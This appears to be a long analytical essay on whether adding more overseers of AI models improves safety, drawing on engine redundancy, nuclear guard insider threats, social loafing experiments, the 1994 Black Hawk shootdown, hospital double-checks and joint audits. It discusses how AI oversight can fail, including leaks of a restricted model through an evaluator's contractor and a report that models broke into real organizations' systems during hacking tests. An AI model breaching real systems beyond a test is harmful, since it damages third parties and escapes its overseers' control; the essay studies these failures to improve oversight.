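The second engine makes the aircraft much safer, but the third makes it slightly less safe, and the fourth raises the chance of losing the aircraft to about 4.0%. Each added engine divides the chance of all the engines stopping by ten, so the benefit soon becomes very small, while the chance of an explosion rises by nearly one percentage point each time.

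Adding an engine to the *n* already fitted helps only if *h*ⁿ(1 − *h*) is greater than *c*(1 − *c*)ⁿ, where *h* is the chance that an engine stops harmlessly and *c* is the chance that it fails catastrophically. The left side is the reduction in the risk that every engine stops, and the right side is the added risk of destruction.

Sagan himself made a harsher assumption, that 40% of engine failures would take out all the other engines. If each engine fails on 10% of flights, a single-engine aircraft is lost on 10% of flights, a two-engine aircraft on 8.2%, and a three-engine aircraft on 11.5%. An aircraft with three engines would therefore be less safe than an aircraft with one.

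Boeing made a similar calculation with realistic figures and concluded that two engines would make the 777 safer than three or more. It could do so because it had data on how jet engines fail. Sagan points out that in more complex systems and organizations, the chances of very rare events are hard to predict, so it is hard to know when to stop adding safeguards.

### Traitors among the guards

Sagan saw the same danger in adding guards at nuclear plants. Each new guard strengthens the force but might also be an insider threat, someone who helps the attackers.

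Bunn replied that a larger force can overpower a lone traitor and has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody does a critical task alone. The guards of Russian nuclear weapons follow a three-person rule.

Some invented numbers show how much this reply could matter. Suppose each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor. A force of five then has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one traitor, and a force of twenty has an 18.2% chance. But if it takes only one traitor to defeat the small force and at least two to defeat the large one, the large force is safer, because it has only a 1.7% chance of containing two or more.

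That figure assumes that traitors act separately, and they may not. Bunn and Sagan's later *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which conspiracies made up about 10% of insider crimes. It also describes the 1984 killing of India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi. After death threats, officials had put extra security staff at her residence, mainly to stop an attack from outside. Two guards then conspired to kill her. One was new, but the other was a long-standing bodyguard and Gandhi's favourite, so turning away recruits would not have removed the danger.

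The two-person rule can also fail from a common cause. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both managers to help.

Bunn and Sagan report that in one database, guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. This is a reason to watch guards, but we can't infer from it how likely any one guard is to steal, or whether hiring more guards increases total thefts.

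Ghaffarzadegan modelled what happens when a site keeps hiring guards but can't vet and supervise more people than before. In the simulation, security improved at first, then fell before reaching its target as more infiltrators got in. Managers responded by hiring more guards, which made security worse. This result depends on the assumption that supervision doesn't grow with the force. Ghaffarzadegan also notes two objections to Sagan. Yellman thought Sagan had overstated the dangers of redundancy, and Apostolakis doubted that extra guards are redundant units, because one guard may not be able to do the whole job alone.

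Sagan later said in a panel discussion recorded by Stanford's security research centre (CISAC, 2017) that the exchange with Bunn had shown them how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

Bunn's reply applies only partly to AI overseers. If all overseers must approve a model and a developer bribes one of them, the others can still block it. But if one overseer's employee copies the model and gives it away, the honest overseers can't get it back, however many there are. The two-person rule therefore protects against leaks better than extra overseers do.

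### Each overseer is another place for a leak

Overseers need access to what they check. They may get a model before its release, or a version with some protections switched off to measure what it can do. SecureBio, for example, tested the faulty early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's classifiers switched off. Nobody has reported a leak from that work, but an intruder using the same access would have found a model much more willing to help than the one OpenAI released.

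Evaluators may also hold hazardous test material, such as questions about making a biological weapon and the expert answers used to grade the model's replies. That material could be dangerous even if the model never leaked.

The clearest reported leak through evaluation work happened in April 2026. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at hacking, to selected organizations. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, a small group in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group located the model by combining that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company.

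Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, and Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a California state security bulletin, says that Anthropic has since revoked the group's access. Anthropic could do this because the group didn't control the system on which it was using the model. If the group had copied the model's parameters, revoking access wouldn't have stopped it from using the model.

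The evidence for leaks through overseers is thin. This seems to be the only publicly reported case from 2025 or 2026 in which outsiders reached a restricted model through evaluation work, and it may not have involved an overseer in the usual sense. According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, Bloomberg withheld the contractor's name for security reasons, so readers can't tell whether the contractor was checking for danger or doing some other kind of evaluation. Other leaks may have gone unnoticed or unreported, and one known case isn't enough to estimate how often they happen.

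Leaks can also come from sources other than overseers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, notes that Anthropic had earlier exposed details of the model in a public database. The article also quotes David Lindner, a corporate security chief, who thought that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that each additional person made a leak more likely. An evaluator with ten testers adds little to the risk of a leak when thousands of people already have access, but it may add much more when only the developer and one government institute have the model.

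Testing can create other hazards too. In 2026, models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests run with Irregular, an outside testing company. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular traced all the disclosed breaches to the same issue. Tests that should have been sealed off had a live internet connection. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this at the time, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Here an outside checker introduced a new danger, which reached all four developers because they relied on the same checker.

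### Adding the two effects together

When overseers share a weakness, adding another catches fewer extra dangerous models, so even a small new hazard can outweigh the benefit. For illustration, suppose each overseer independently has a 2% chance of leaking a dangerous model to people who would misuse it, and that a leak is as bad as a miss. Each overseer misses 20% of dangerous models, and all must approve a release.

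If the overseers' misses are independent, adding a third overseer to two lowers the chance that a dangerous model is released or leaked, from 7.8% to 6.6%. With a beta of 0.3, the third overseer raises that chance slightly, from 11.7% to 11.8%. The second overseer is well worth having in both cases, because the chance with only one is 21.6%.

The risk of leaks depends more on how many people and systems have access than on how many organizations do the checking. A developer could let several overseers test a model at one secure site, give each tester access only during the test, and require two people for the most sensitive work. The SAFE AI Act's plan to put government evaluators inside AI companies might also reduce the number of outside systems that need access.

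But if the developer runs the shared site, a network fault or a hidden restriction on what visitors can see could mislead every overseer there. Overseers can limit that risk by bringing their own tests and checking for themselves which version of the model they have.

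## Estimate how far each overseer relaxes when others also check

The calculations so far mostly leave out social shirking by assuming that an overseer checks as carefully when others also check as it would alone. To judge an arrangement, we need to know how much relaxing it can tolerate and how much its overseers are likely to relax.

### The break-even miss rate

Suppose an overseer working alone misses a share *m* of dangerous models, but when *n* overseers check, each relaxes and misses a larger share *r*. If they judge independently and any one of them can block a release, together they miss *r*ⁿ. They do worse than the lone overseer only if *r*ⁿ is greater than *m*.

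An overseer that misses 20% alone can relax a lot before adding others makes the group worse than one overseer. Two overseers do worse than one only if each misses more than about 45%. That threshold rises to 58% for three, as already given, and 72% for five.

When overseers are very good, a small drop in how much each catches can cancel the benefit of adding a second. If one overseer misses 1% of problems when working alone, two together do no better once each misses 10%. Each then misses ten times as many problems, but its catch rate has fallen only from 99% to 90%, which few outsiders would notice.

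One overseer may relax more than the other. The pair's miss rate is the first overseer's miss rate multiplied by the second's, so if the original overseer still misses 20% of dangerous models, a newcomer that catches nothing leaves the total at 20%. If the original relaxes until it misses 40%, the newcomer must catch half of the dangerous models to bring the total back to 20%. Anyone considering another overseer should therefore ask what the existing one is likely to stop doing.

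Shared weaknesses lower the break-even rate a little. If 6 of every 100 dangerous models would get past any overseer, as in the earlier example with a beta of 0.3, two overseers break even when each misses about 42%. The rate falls further if both relax on the same models. Suppose each gives some models a full check, which misses 20% of dangerous ones, and others a quick look, which misses 80%. If both give the quick look to the same models, perhaps those from a developer with a good reputation, they break even when each misses 36% on average, which would happen if about a quarter of the models got the quick look.

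### Sagan's guards and Bunn's curves

Sagan used numbers to illustrate shirking among guards at a nuclear plant, and Bunn showed how much the conclusion depends on those numbers. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective. Each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so two guards are each 60% effective, three are each 45% effective, and six are useless. If only one guard needs to succeed, *n* guards who are each effective with probability *e* together succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

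Bunn kept the starting figure but multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added, instead of subtracting 15 points. Bunn also tried a multiplier of 0.95, and a curve on which guards improve one another at first. On that curve, a lone guard at a large site is only 10% effective. Each added guard makes every guard 1.2 times as effective until there are ten, and each guard added after that reduces every guard's effectiveness by 5%. The table gives the effectiveness of the whole force.

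| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Improve, then decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

With Sagan's subtraction, the second guard helps, the third does slight harm, and five guards do worse than one. With the 0.85 multiplier, the force peaks near 92% at five guards and then declines slowly. Bunn is right that it never collapses, but by the same formula fourteen guards would do slightly worse than one. With 0.95, the force soon gets close to 100% and stays there as many more guards are added.

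Sagan and Bunn could therefore agree that guards shirk and still disagree about hiring more of them. They differ over the shape of the curve and where a real site falls on it. Evidence from small forces wouldn't help much to settle this, because subtracting 15 points and multiplying by 0.85 give results only three points apart for two guards, but 36 points apart for five.

Bunn thought multiplication more plausible because many sites around the world employ large numbers of guards, so the people who run them evidently don't believe that guards become useless after the first few. This is fairly weak evidence, since attacks are so rare that a manager could be wrong about this for an entire career without finding out.

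Neither author had data, again because attacks are rare. American officials assess nuclear sites partly with software that simulates battles between guards and attackers, based on records of past fights between small military units. The software doesn't explicitly model guards relaxing as their numbers grow, so its results predictably favor more guards. Bunn saw more promise in exercises, where mock attackers try to break in and both sides carry weapons similar to laser-tag guns. But the guards know when an exercise is happening and are unlikely to shirk during it. Bunn also wanted independent teams to design the exercises, because guard forces would be reluctant to consider that shirking might undermine their own performance.

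AI overseers should be easier to study. Someone could plant 100 faults in the work an overseer checks when it believes it is the only checker, and another 100 when it knows that others will check too. A rise from 20 misses to 45 would be unlikely to be chance, but a rise from 20 to 30 could be. The faults would have to arrive as part of ordinary work, or the overseer would recognise the trial and check more carefully than usual. If such a trial isn't possible, comparing the hours an overseer spent and the tests it ran before and after a second one joined would give a rougher estimate.

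The faults should also vary in difficulty. Bunn objected that Sagan measured effectiveness against a single unspecified threat, although a force that reliably beats three attackers may lose to ten. Extra guards might help a great deal against ten attackers even if they add nothing against three. Similarly, a third overseer could look useless on faults that any competent tester finds but still be worth having for the hard ones.

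### The volunteer's dilemma

Game theory offers a way to predict how much each overseer will relax, based on what it stands to gain or lose. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a group in which everyone benefits if at least one member acts, but whoever acts gives something up. Several overseers might be in this position if they all noticed a worrying test result. Following it up would take staff time and might start a fight with the developer, so each would prefer that another did it.

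In Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke's version, the benefit is worth 1 to each player and acting costs *c*. A player who acts always gets 1 − *c*, while a player who holds back gets 1 if at least one other player acts and nothing otherwise.

Let *q* be the chance that any one player holds back. The chance that the other *n* − 1 players all hold back is *q*ⁿ⁻¹, so holding back is worth 1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹ on average. The game has one symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which all players act with the same probability and none can gain by changing it. In this equilibrium, acting and holding back are worth the same, so *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*. The chance that nobody acts is *q*ⁿ, or *c* to the power *n*/(*n* − 1).

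With a cost of one fifth of the benefit, the results are as follows.

| Players | Each one acts | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 55% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 16% | 16.7% |

A lone player always acts, because nobody else will and the benefit outweighs the effort. As the group grows, each player becomes so much less likely to act that the chance of nobody acting rises toward 20%. The players gain nothing from the effort they save, because each still gets 0.8 on average, the same as a player who always acted.

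In the game, anyone who acts succeeds, so a second volunteer adds nothing. Overseers are fallible, so a second one can help. Suppose checking still takes effort equal to one fifth of the benefit, but an overseer who checks has only an 80% chance of catching the danger. One overseer misses 20% of dangers. In the same kind of equilibrium, two overseers miss about 6%, three miss 12.5% and four miss nearly 16%. A group does worse than a single overseer only when it has eight or more members. Two is the best number here because each overseer still checks 94% of the time and can catch what the other misses.

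Inaction is less likely when acting requires a smaller sacrifice relative to what is at stake. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* concludes that a group may cooperate better if failure does more damage. In the original game, if the sacrifice is one twentieth of the benefit instead of one fifth, the chance that nobody acts is 0.25% with two players and never exceeds 5%, however many players there are. We might therefore expect overseers to relax less over catastrophic dangers than over minor ones, provided that they believe the danger is real and would suffer from it themselves.

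The game also has equilibria in which one particular player always acts and the others never do. Nobody then has a reason to change, and the job always gets done. Overseers that can talk to one another could agree on which of them will follow up a warning. *Let George Do It* points out that it isn't hard to find large groups that have overcome this sort of free-riding, so the table is better read as describing overseers that don't coordinate.

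### What it costs to be careful

*Redundancy and Reliability* treats monitoring as a matter of degree, whereas a player in the volunteer's dilemma either acts or doesn't. Each member of a team chooses how careful to be. A lower miss rate takes more effort, and if an error gets past the whole team, every member suffers the same penalty. As the team grows, each member's own care is less likely to determine whether an error is caught, so each member's miss rate rises.

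A larger team still misses less overall if the cost of removing one more percentage point of misses more than doubles whenever a member's miss rate halves, for example from 40% to 20%. If that cost less than doubles, the larger team misses more. Formally, the team misses less only if the elasticity of the marginal cost of monitoring, with respect to a member's miss rate, is greater than 1.

If the effort needed to cut the miss rate by another percentage point exactly doubles each time the miss rate halves, every halving takes the same effort, say another month of testing. Two overseers then let their individual miss rates rise from 20% to 45%, and three let theirs rise to 58%. These are the break-even rates, so the combined miss rate stays at 20%. If the effort per point quadruples with each halving instead, two overseers relax only to 34% each and together miss 12%, while three relax to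 45% each and together miss 9%. Adding overseers helps in this case because relaxing slightly saves each one a lot of effort, which leaves little reason to relax further.

An evaluator's managers can estimate how steeply effort rises as checking becomes more careful. If careful checking means running a long list of similar tests, effort probably rises gently, and overseers could relax a lot. If scarce experts need months to find the last few dangers, effort rises steeply. Each overseer would then cut the most demanding part of its work, but the group should still be more reliable than a single overseer.

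The economist Hal Varian reached a similar result for computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In his model, if reliability depends on everyone's total effort and the agents are identical, adding agents leaves the total unchanged. If the agents differ, the one with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. A new overseer then improves reliability only if it has a stronger motive or cheaper methods than the existing overseers. Otherwise it wastes money but does no harm.

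In Varian's model, reliability may be lower when agents check one after another than when they choose at the same time, and it is never higher. The agent that moves first can choose to do nothing, knowing that the second will see this and step in. If the first agent is the one that cares more, the job then falls to the one that cares less. Varian therefore advises putting the agent with less to gain, relative to its costs, first. Under this advice, a developer would test its own model before an outside evaluator does unless the developer had the stronger motive to find dangers.

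Varian also considered systems whose reliability depends on the least effort anyone makes. Disjunctive approval can work this way when a developer can choose its approver, because an overseer then gains nothing by being stricter than the laxest one.

Penalties can restore the effort that overseers withhold when others also check. In the total-effort case, Varian would fine the agent that can prevent failure at the lowest cost, by an amount equal to the losses that failure causes the others. *Redundancy and Reliability* assumes that every member suffers when the system fails. An outside evaluator that faces no penalty for failure and has no reputation to lose may do little work even when it is the only checker, in which case the presence of others does not explain its low effort.

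### Overseers that want something else

In the models so far, every overseer wants the danger caught. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003), agents may prefer a different policy from the political principal, such as a legislature, that gives them a task. The principal decides how many agents should handle the task, and the agents choose their own policies or levels of effort.

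Ting found that redundancy can help a principal whose agents don't share its aims. Redundancy helps less if even one agent has views fairly close to the principal's. Several agents can be less effective than one when they leave the work to one another. The principal may not need a second agent if it can take the task away from the first.

Suppose a legislature wants strict testing of AI models, but the responsible agency would rather help the industry grow. Giving a second agency the same task, or credibly threatening to move the task elsewhere, could then be worthwhile. If the existing agency already wants strict testing, a second agency would add less and might give the first an excuse to do less. Before duplicating an overseer's job, a legislature should find out whether the overseer is failing because it disagrees with the policy or because it lacks the money and staff to carry it out.

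### Free-riding and diffusion of responsibility

An overseer that free-rides has concluded, perhaps correctly, that its effort would add little. In *diffusion of responsibility*, which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described in 1968, each person or agent feels less duty to act because others could act too. Diekmann noted that the volunteer's dilemma often produces the same outcome. Free-riding and diffusion of responsibility can be hard to tell apart from outside, but they call for different remedies.

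A free-rider should do more if checking gets easier or the penalty they face for a miss gets larger. Someone who feels that the job belongs to somebody else may do nothing even when acting would take a few seconds. A bigger penalty for the whole group may not help much in that case, but assigning the job to one named person might. Individual feedback could reduce both problems. In one experiment, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who expected it checked about as well together as alone.

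Ghaffarzadegan also describes *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people who are unsure whether something is wrong see that nobody else is worried and conclude that all is well. An evaluator might take a colleague's silence about a strange result as a sign that the colleague had looked into it. The evaluator would be misreading the evidence, which a penalty or a sense of duty would not necessarily correct. Asking each overseer to write down its findings before it hears from the others might prevent the mistake.

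*Too Many Steps of Review?*, a Law & Liberty essay by a writer who used to run a university department, describes administrative documents that went to a series of offices for comment and approval. Some came back with glaring errors, apparently because everyone assumed that someone else would read them carefully. The writer thinks a single office would have done better in those cases, but adds that they weren't common. The essay also suggests that American courts review ordinary economic laws leniently partly so that legislatures won't rely on judges to catch bad ones.

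### The Black Hawk shootdown

On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone that protected the Kurds from Iraqi aircraft. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote afterwards that "not just one, but a series of safeguards" had been in place to prevent such an accident.

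*Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, describes how the safeguards failed. The fighter pilots didn't know that the Black Hawk helicopters were in the area. They picked up two slow contacts on radar, tried and failed to identify them electronically, and twice reported them to an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew was there to identify unknown aircraft and warn of threats. The crew knew the helicopters had flown into the zone, and several members had access to electronic information about friendly aircraft near the contacts, but nobody told the pilots.

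The AWACS also carried an officer with authority to stop the fighters from attacking. The rules required the pilots to report the interception to this officer, but they didn't. The officer knew about it anyway and did not intervene, later testifying that the pilots had not seemed committed to an attack and had then acted faster than expected. About a week earlier, an officer in the same post had ordered F-15 pilots to abandon an interception. They ignored the first calls but eventually turned back, so this safeguard could work when the officer used it.

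The last check was between the two pilots. The lead pilot flew past, mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and asked the wingman to confirm. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident* that the wingman answered "tally two". The lead pilot took this as confirmation, but the wingman later testified that it meant only that two helicopters were in sight. The wingman, an instructor and senior squadron supervisor, had not identified the helicopters as Iraqi but let the attack go ahead. Only one of the two pilots who had nominally checked the target had decided what it was.

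Crew members aboard the AWACS had overlapping duties, and each group thought that part of the job belonged to another. The surveillance crew said that it was responsible for the area south of the no-fly zone. The other controllers thought that surveillance had to identify unknown aircraft anywhere, and Air Force regulations did make surveillance responsible for unknown aircraft inside the zone. According to the encyclopedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, one officer answered "No one is responsible" when investigators asked who was supposed to track the helicopters. Another said "I did nothing" when asked what action followed the pilots' report of seeing two helicopters.

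Free-riding is a poor explanation for the crew's silence, because a radio call would have taken almost no effort and nobody aboard stood to gain from staying silent. Diffusion of responsibility fits better, but so does confusion about who had which job, and people who are confused about that haven't relaxed.

The behavior of the extra experts looks more like shirking. The crew was flying its first mission together, so commanders had added experienced staff to answer questions and explain local practice. Leveson and colleagues write that one of them was taking a break in the galley while the other had gone to the rest area, read a book and taken a nap. They may have felt free to do so because a full crew was on duty. They may also have been tired or careless, and nobody can say how they would have behaved as the only controllers aboard.

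There were many other causes. The helicopters and fighters used different radio frequencies, and their radios were largely incompatible. The AWACS crew had done one simulator session, with some members absent, instead of the required two. The fighter pilots had trained on photographs of helicopters taken from the ground, which are little help in recognizing a helicopter from above. One official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 separate mistakes. The witnesses faced possible courts-martial, which gave them a reason to describe any neglected task as someone else's.

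We can't estimate from this one accident how often several controllers miss a danger that a single controller would have caught. The operation had flown for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident, and an estimate would need to include the warnings that controllers did pass on during that time. Commanders treated unclear duties as one of the causes. The day after the accident, they began defining the AWACS crew's responsibilities more closely, adding helicopter flight times to the daily orders, and requiring spoken confirmation that each aircraft's electronic identification worked before it entered the zone.

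## Compare the estimate with experiments on human checkers

Psychologists have studied social shirking, as Sagan called it, under the name *social loafing*. In 2018 the psychologist Dietlind Cymek tested whether it could cancel the benefit of a second checker. In the two experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people did several tasks at once, including checking an automated system's work. Some checked alone, while others shared the checking with a partner and expected only the team's result to count.

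People who shared the checking made fewer checks, and each found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone. When Cymek combined the partners' results, pairs did no better than one person. Partners who expected individual feedback checked about as well as people working alone, and their combined results were better than one person's.

Even if each partner finds 25% fewer failures than a lone checker, the pair can still find more. Suppose a lone checker finds 80% of failures, so each partner finds 60%. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 16%, compared with the lone checker's 20%. The pair does worse only if a lone checker finds more than about 89%. So people in Cymek's experiments may have been very good at the task when alone, or partners may have tended to miss the same failures. The pairs may also have had a small advantage that the experiments could not detect.

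In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people, all but one of them students, helped run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. An automated controller diagnosed the state of the plant's reaction chambers 144 times, and participants could verify each diagnosis by opening two sets of raw data. People working alone fully verified 112 diagnoses on average. People who thought a crewmate was verifying the same diagnoses fully verified 85 each, and the two partners covered 125 between them.

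Each partner therefore left 41% of the diagnoses unverified, compared with 22% for someone working alone. That is a big drop in effort, but 41% is still below the break-even rate of 47% for a lone checker who misses 22%. Together, the partners left 13% unverified. Their lead over the lone checkers was small enough to be chance, and the researchers concluded that loafing can cancel the whole gain. The figures also fit a real gain that 36 people were too few to confirm.

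However, the pairs' lead had almost disappeared after about the first eight minutes. People working alone verified slightly more as the session went on, while people with a partner verified slightly less. The controller never made a mistake, so we can't tell how many failures the extra checks would have caught.

### When one person checks after another

AI overseers often work in sequence, because an outside evaluator may receive a model only after its developer has tested it. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes experiments, published by Cymek and Manzey in 2022, in which two people checked the quality of chemicals one after the other while also doing other tasks. The first person didn't relax, and neither did the second when the first one's verdicts were hidden. When the verdicts were visible and nearly always right,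 the second person checked much less and missed more of the remaining defects than someone working alone. Pairs found more defects than one person whether or not the verdicts were visible.

For the 2024 experiments, Cymek removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, with Fs as decoys. Only one image in ten contained an E. Targets are also rare in real screening, and people tend to miss things they seldom see.

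In the first experiment, which had 60 participants, the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks. A person working alone found 40% of the targets and a pair found 71%. Each inspector in a pair spent about as long per image as a person working alone. If misses were independent, the paired inspectors' individual results imply that a pair would find 73%, which is close to the actual 71%, so partners shared few blind spots.

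In the second experiment, with 57 participants, Cymek showed second inspectors scripted marks that supposedly came from the first inspector. The marks were all correct for three quarters of the session and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. First inspectors may have tried harder because they knew someone would see their work.

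In the last quarter of that experiment, pairs found 67% of the targets and people working alone found 36%. The pairing was partly artificial, because the second inspectors saw scripted marks instead of the first inspectors' real ones, and Cymek then combined the two groups' finds. Real marks would have been much less complete, and a second inspector who noticed this might have searched harder.

Other studies suggest that a partner's visible mistakes keep people alert. Cymek reports that in the error-checking task in *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997), second checkers spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had gone first, but not when the first person was less reliable. In a simulated search for flaws in a copper part, researchers told some second inspectors that the first was highly experienced. These inspectors found as many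 flaws as those who weren't told this, probably because they could see that the first inspector had found only 66%. An overseer may therefore be most likely to relax when it follows a developer or another overseer with an excellent record.

Hiding the first verdict can prevent this, but the evidence that it improves the final result is weaker. Cymek's pairs found about the same share of targets in both experiments. Cymek also cites a Dutch study of real mammograms, in which two radiologists found slightly more cancers but raised slightly more false alarms when the second didn't know the first one's reading.

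A second inspector increases false alarms, much as a second veto increases wrongful blocks. Pairs who could not see each other's marks averaged 3.0 false alarms over the 320 images, compared with 1.6 for one person. The formula for conjunctive approval predicts roughly this doubling when errors are rare. Second inspectors who saw the scripted marks raised only 0.4 each, so they had become more reluctant to mark anything new.

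### When the first checker is a robot

People may also check less carefully after a machine has checked the same work. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others believed a robot arm had inspected the boards first. The researchers had prepared the robot's marks, which showed 91 of the 96 defects and missed five, all in the last quarter of the session. Students who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2.

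The two groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same area of each board. The researchers think that students who followed the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. These students had also had less practice at finding defects, because the robot had already marked every earlier one, which might explain part of the difference. The result is fragile because there were only five defects to compare, and it would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test.

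If the students kept the robot's correct marks, the robot and student together found about 98% of all the defects, compared with about 80% for a student alone. Following the robot raised the share of the last five defects, which the robot had missed, that students also missed from 15% to 34%. But students still caught about two thirds of the robot's misses, so a student is well worth adding.

The unchanged search times suggest that an overseer's hours and the number of tests it runs are unreliable measures of its effort, since both could stay the same while it finds less.

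### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient gets them. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works out the answer from scratch. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information, such as the dose, that may influence the second.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of these, or 1%, were checked independently. Another 92.5% had a primed check, and the rest had an incomplete check or none.

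Where policy required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower with one than without. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the results are consistent with a useful benefit, no benefit or a modest harm. There were so few independent checks that the results provide almost no evidence about them.

For the other doses, nurses could decide whether to ask for a double check, and they did so about a quarter of the time. When they did, the odds of an error were 29% lower, and the remaining errors were potentially less serious. A colleague may pay more attention to a check that someone chose to request. But nurses who request one may also be more careful in general, or less rushed that day. A check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses, so it is worth finding out which checks are useful.

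Other research helps to explain why independent checks are rare. On the children's wards studied in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, two nurses had to sign for each medicine, and they had come to use primed checking to get the second signature. One nurse asked why they had to repeat the whole process when the dose hadn't changed for three shifts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse all interfered with double-checking. A manager who mistook these problems for shirking might threaten penalties when the ward needed more staff.

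A check can also fail when people do carry it out. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that could still have been corrected when the nurses double-checked, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and passed it.

Some results are more favourable, and *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2019) examines them closely. In a trial of 129,234 doses on three Australian wards, nurses made 29% fewer recorded errors with double checks than with single checks (2.12 versus 2.98 per 1,000 doses). However, the researchers relied on voluntary reports for some kinds of error and probably missed many. Error rates also fell on all three wards during the trial, perhaps because the staff knew about the study.

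A second trial covered 5,238 insulin injections. Double checks seemed to lower the odds of an error by 28%, but once the researchers accounted for the same nurse giving many injections, the estimate fell to 15% and could have been due to chance. Nurses who double-checked also reported their own errors anonymously, while the researchers looked for single-check errors in patients' records. This difference probably made double-checking look better than it was.

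In the third trial, researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. With a double check, 33% caught the wrong dose and 100% caught the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% with a single check. These differences are large, but the double-check group was giving insulin and the single-check group a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the policy.

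Outside the trials, observers in a Finnish hospital recorded 1,058 doses and found that the odds of an error were 56% lower with a double check. Koyama and colleagues rate this study as good, but other differences between the doses that nurses double-checked and those they didn't could explain the result.

Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was little compelling evidence that double-checking reduces errors. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that good studies were scarce but still supported judicious use of independent checks. The research is compatible with that view, because only three of the 13 studies in Koyama's review reported whether or how they separated independent checks from primed ones. A weak average result may therefore mostly reflect weak checks. An AI evaluator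 that reads the developer's conclusions before forming its own is doing something close to a primed check.

### Two firms signing one audit

Joint audits provide evidence about organizations instead of individuals. In a joint audit, two accounting firms share the audit of a company and sign one opinion on its accounts. France has required joint audits since 1966. Velte (2017) notes that the European Commission proposed in 2010 pairing one of the four largest firms, the Big Four, with a smaller one.

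Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, argue that pairing one big firm with one small firm could make audits worse. In their economic model, this pairing creates a free-riding problem, and the two firms can together gather less precise evidence about the accounts than a single auditor would.

Denmark provides a partial test, because in 2005 it stopped requiring joint audits of listed companies. *From joint to single audits* compares companies that used one Big Four firm with companies that kept two auditors. It measures audit quality by abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on accounting estimates and looks unusual for that company. Large ones can be a sign that managers have manipulated the figures. The paper found no evidence of a difference in quality, and most finance chiefs in an accompanying survey saw no difference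 either.

*Consequences of the abandonment of mandatory joint audit* (2017) covers Danish companies from 2002 to 2010. It finds that joint audits, which use two auditors, had higher fees but no significant difference in abnormal accruals. The extra cost shrank over time. In *Who's Watching?*, Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander note that the European Commission had expected joint audits to make auditors more accountable and therefore more sceptical, but that studies of past audits don't show better quality.

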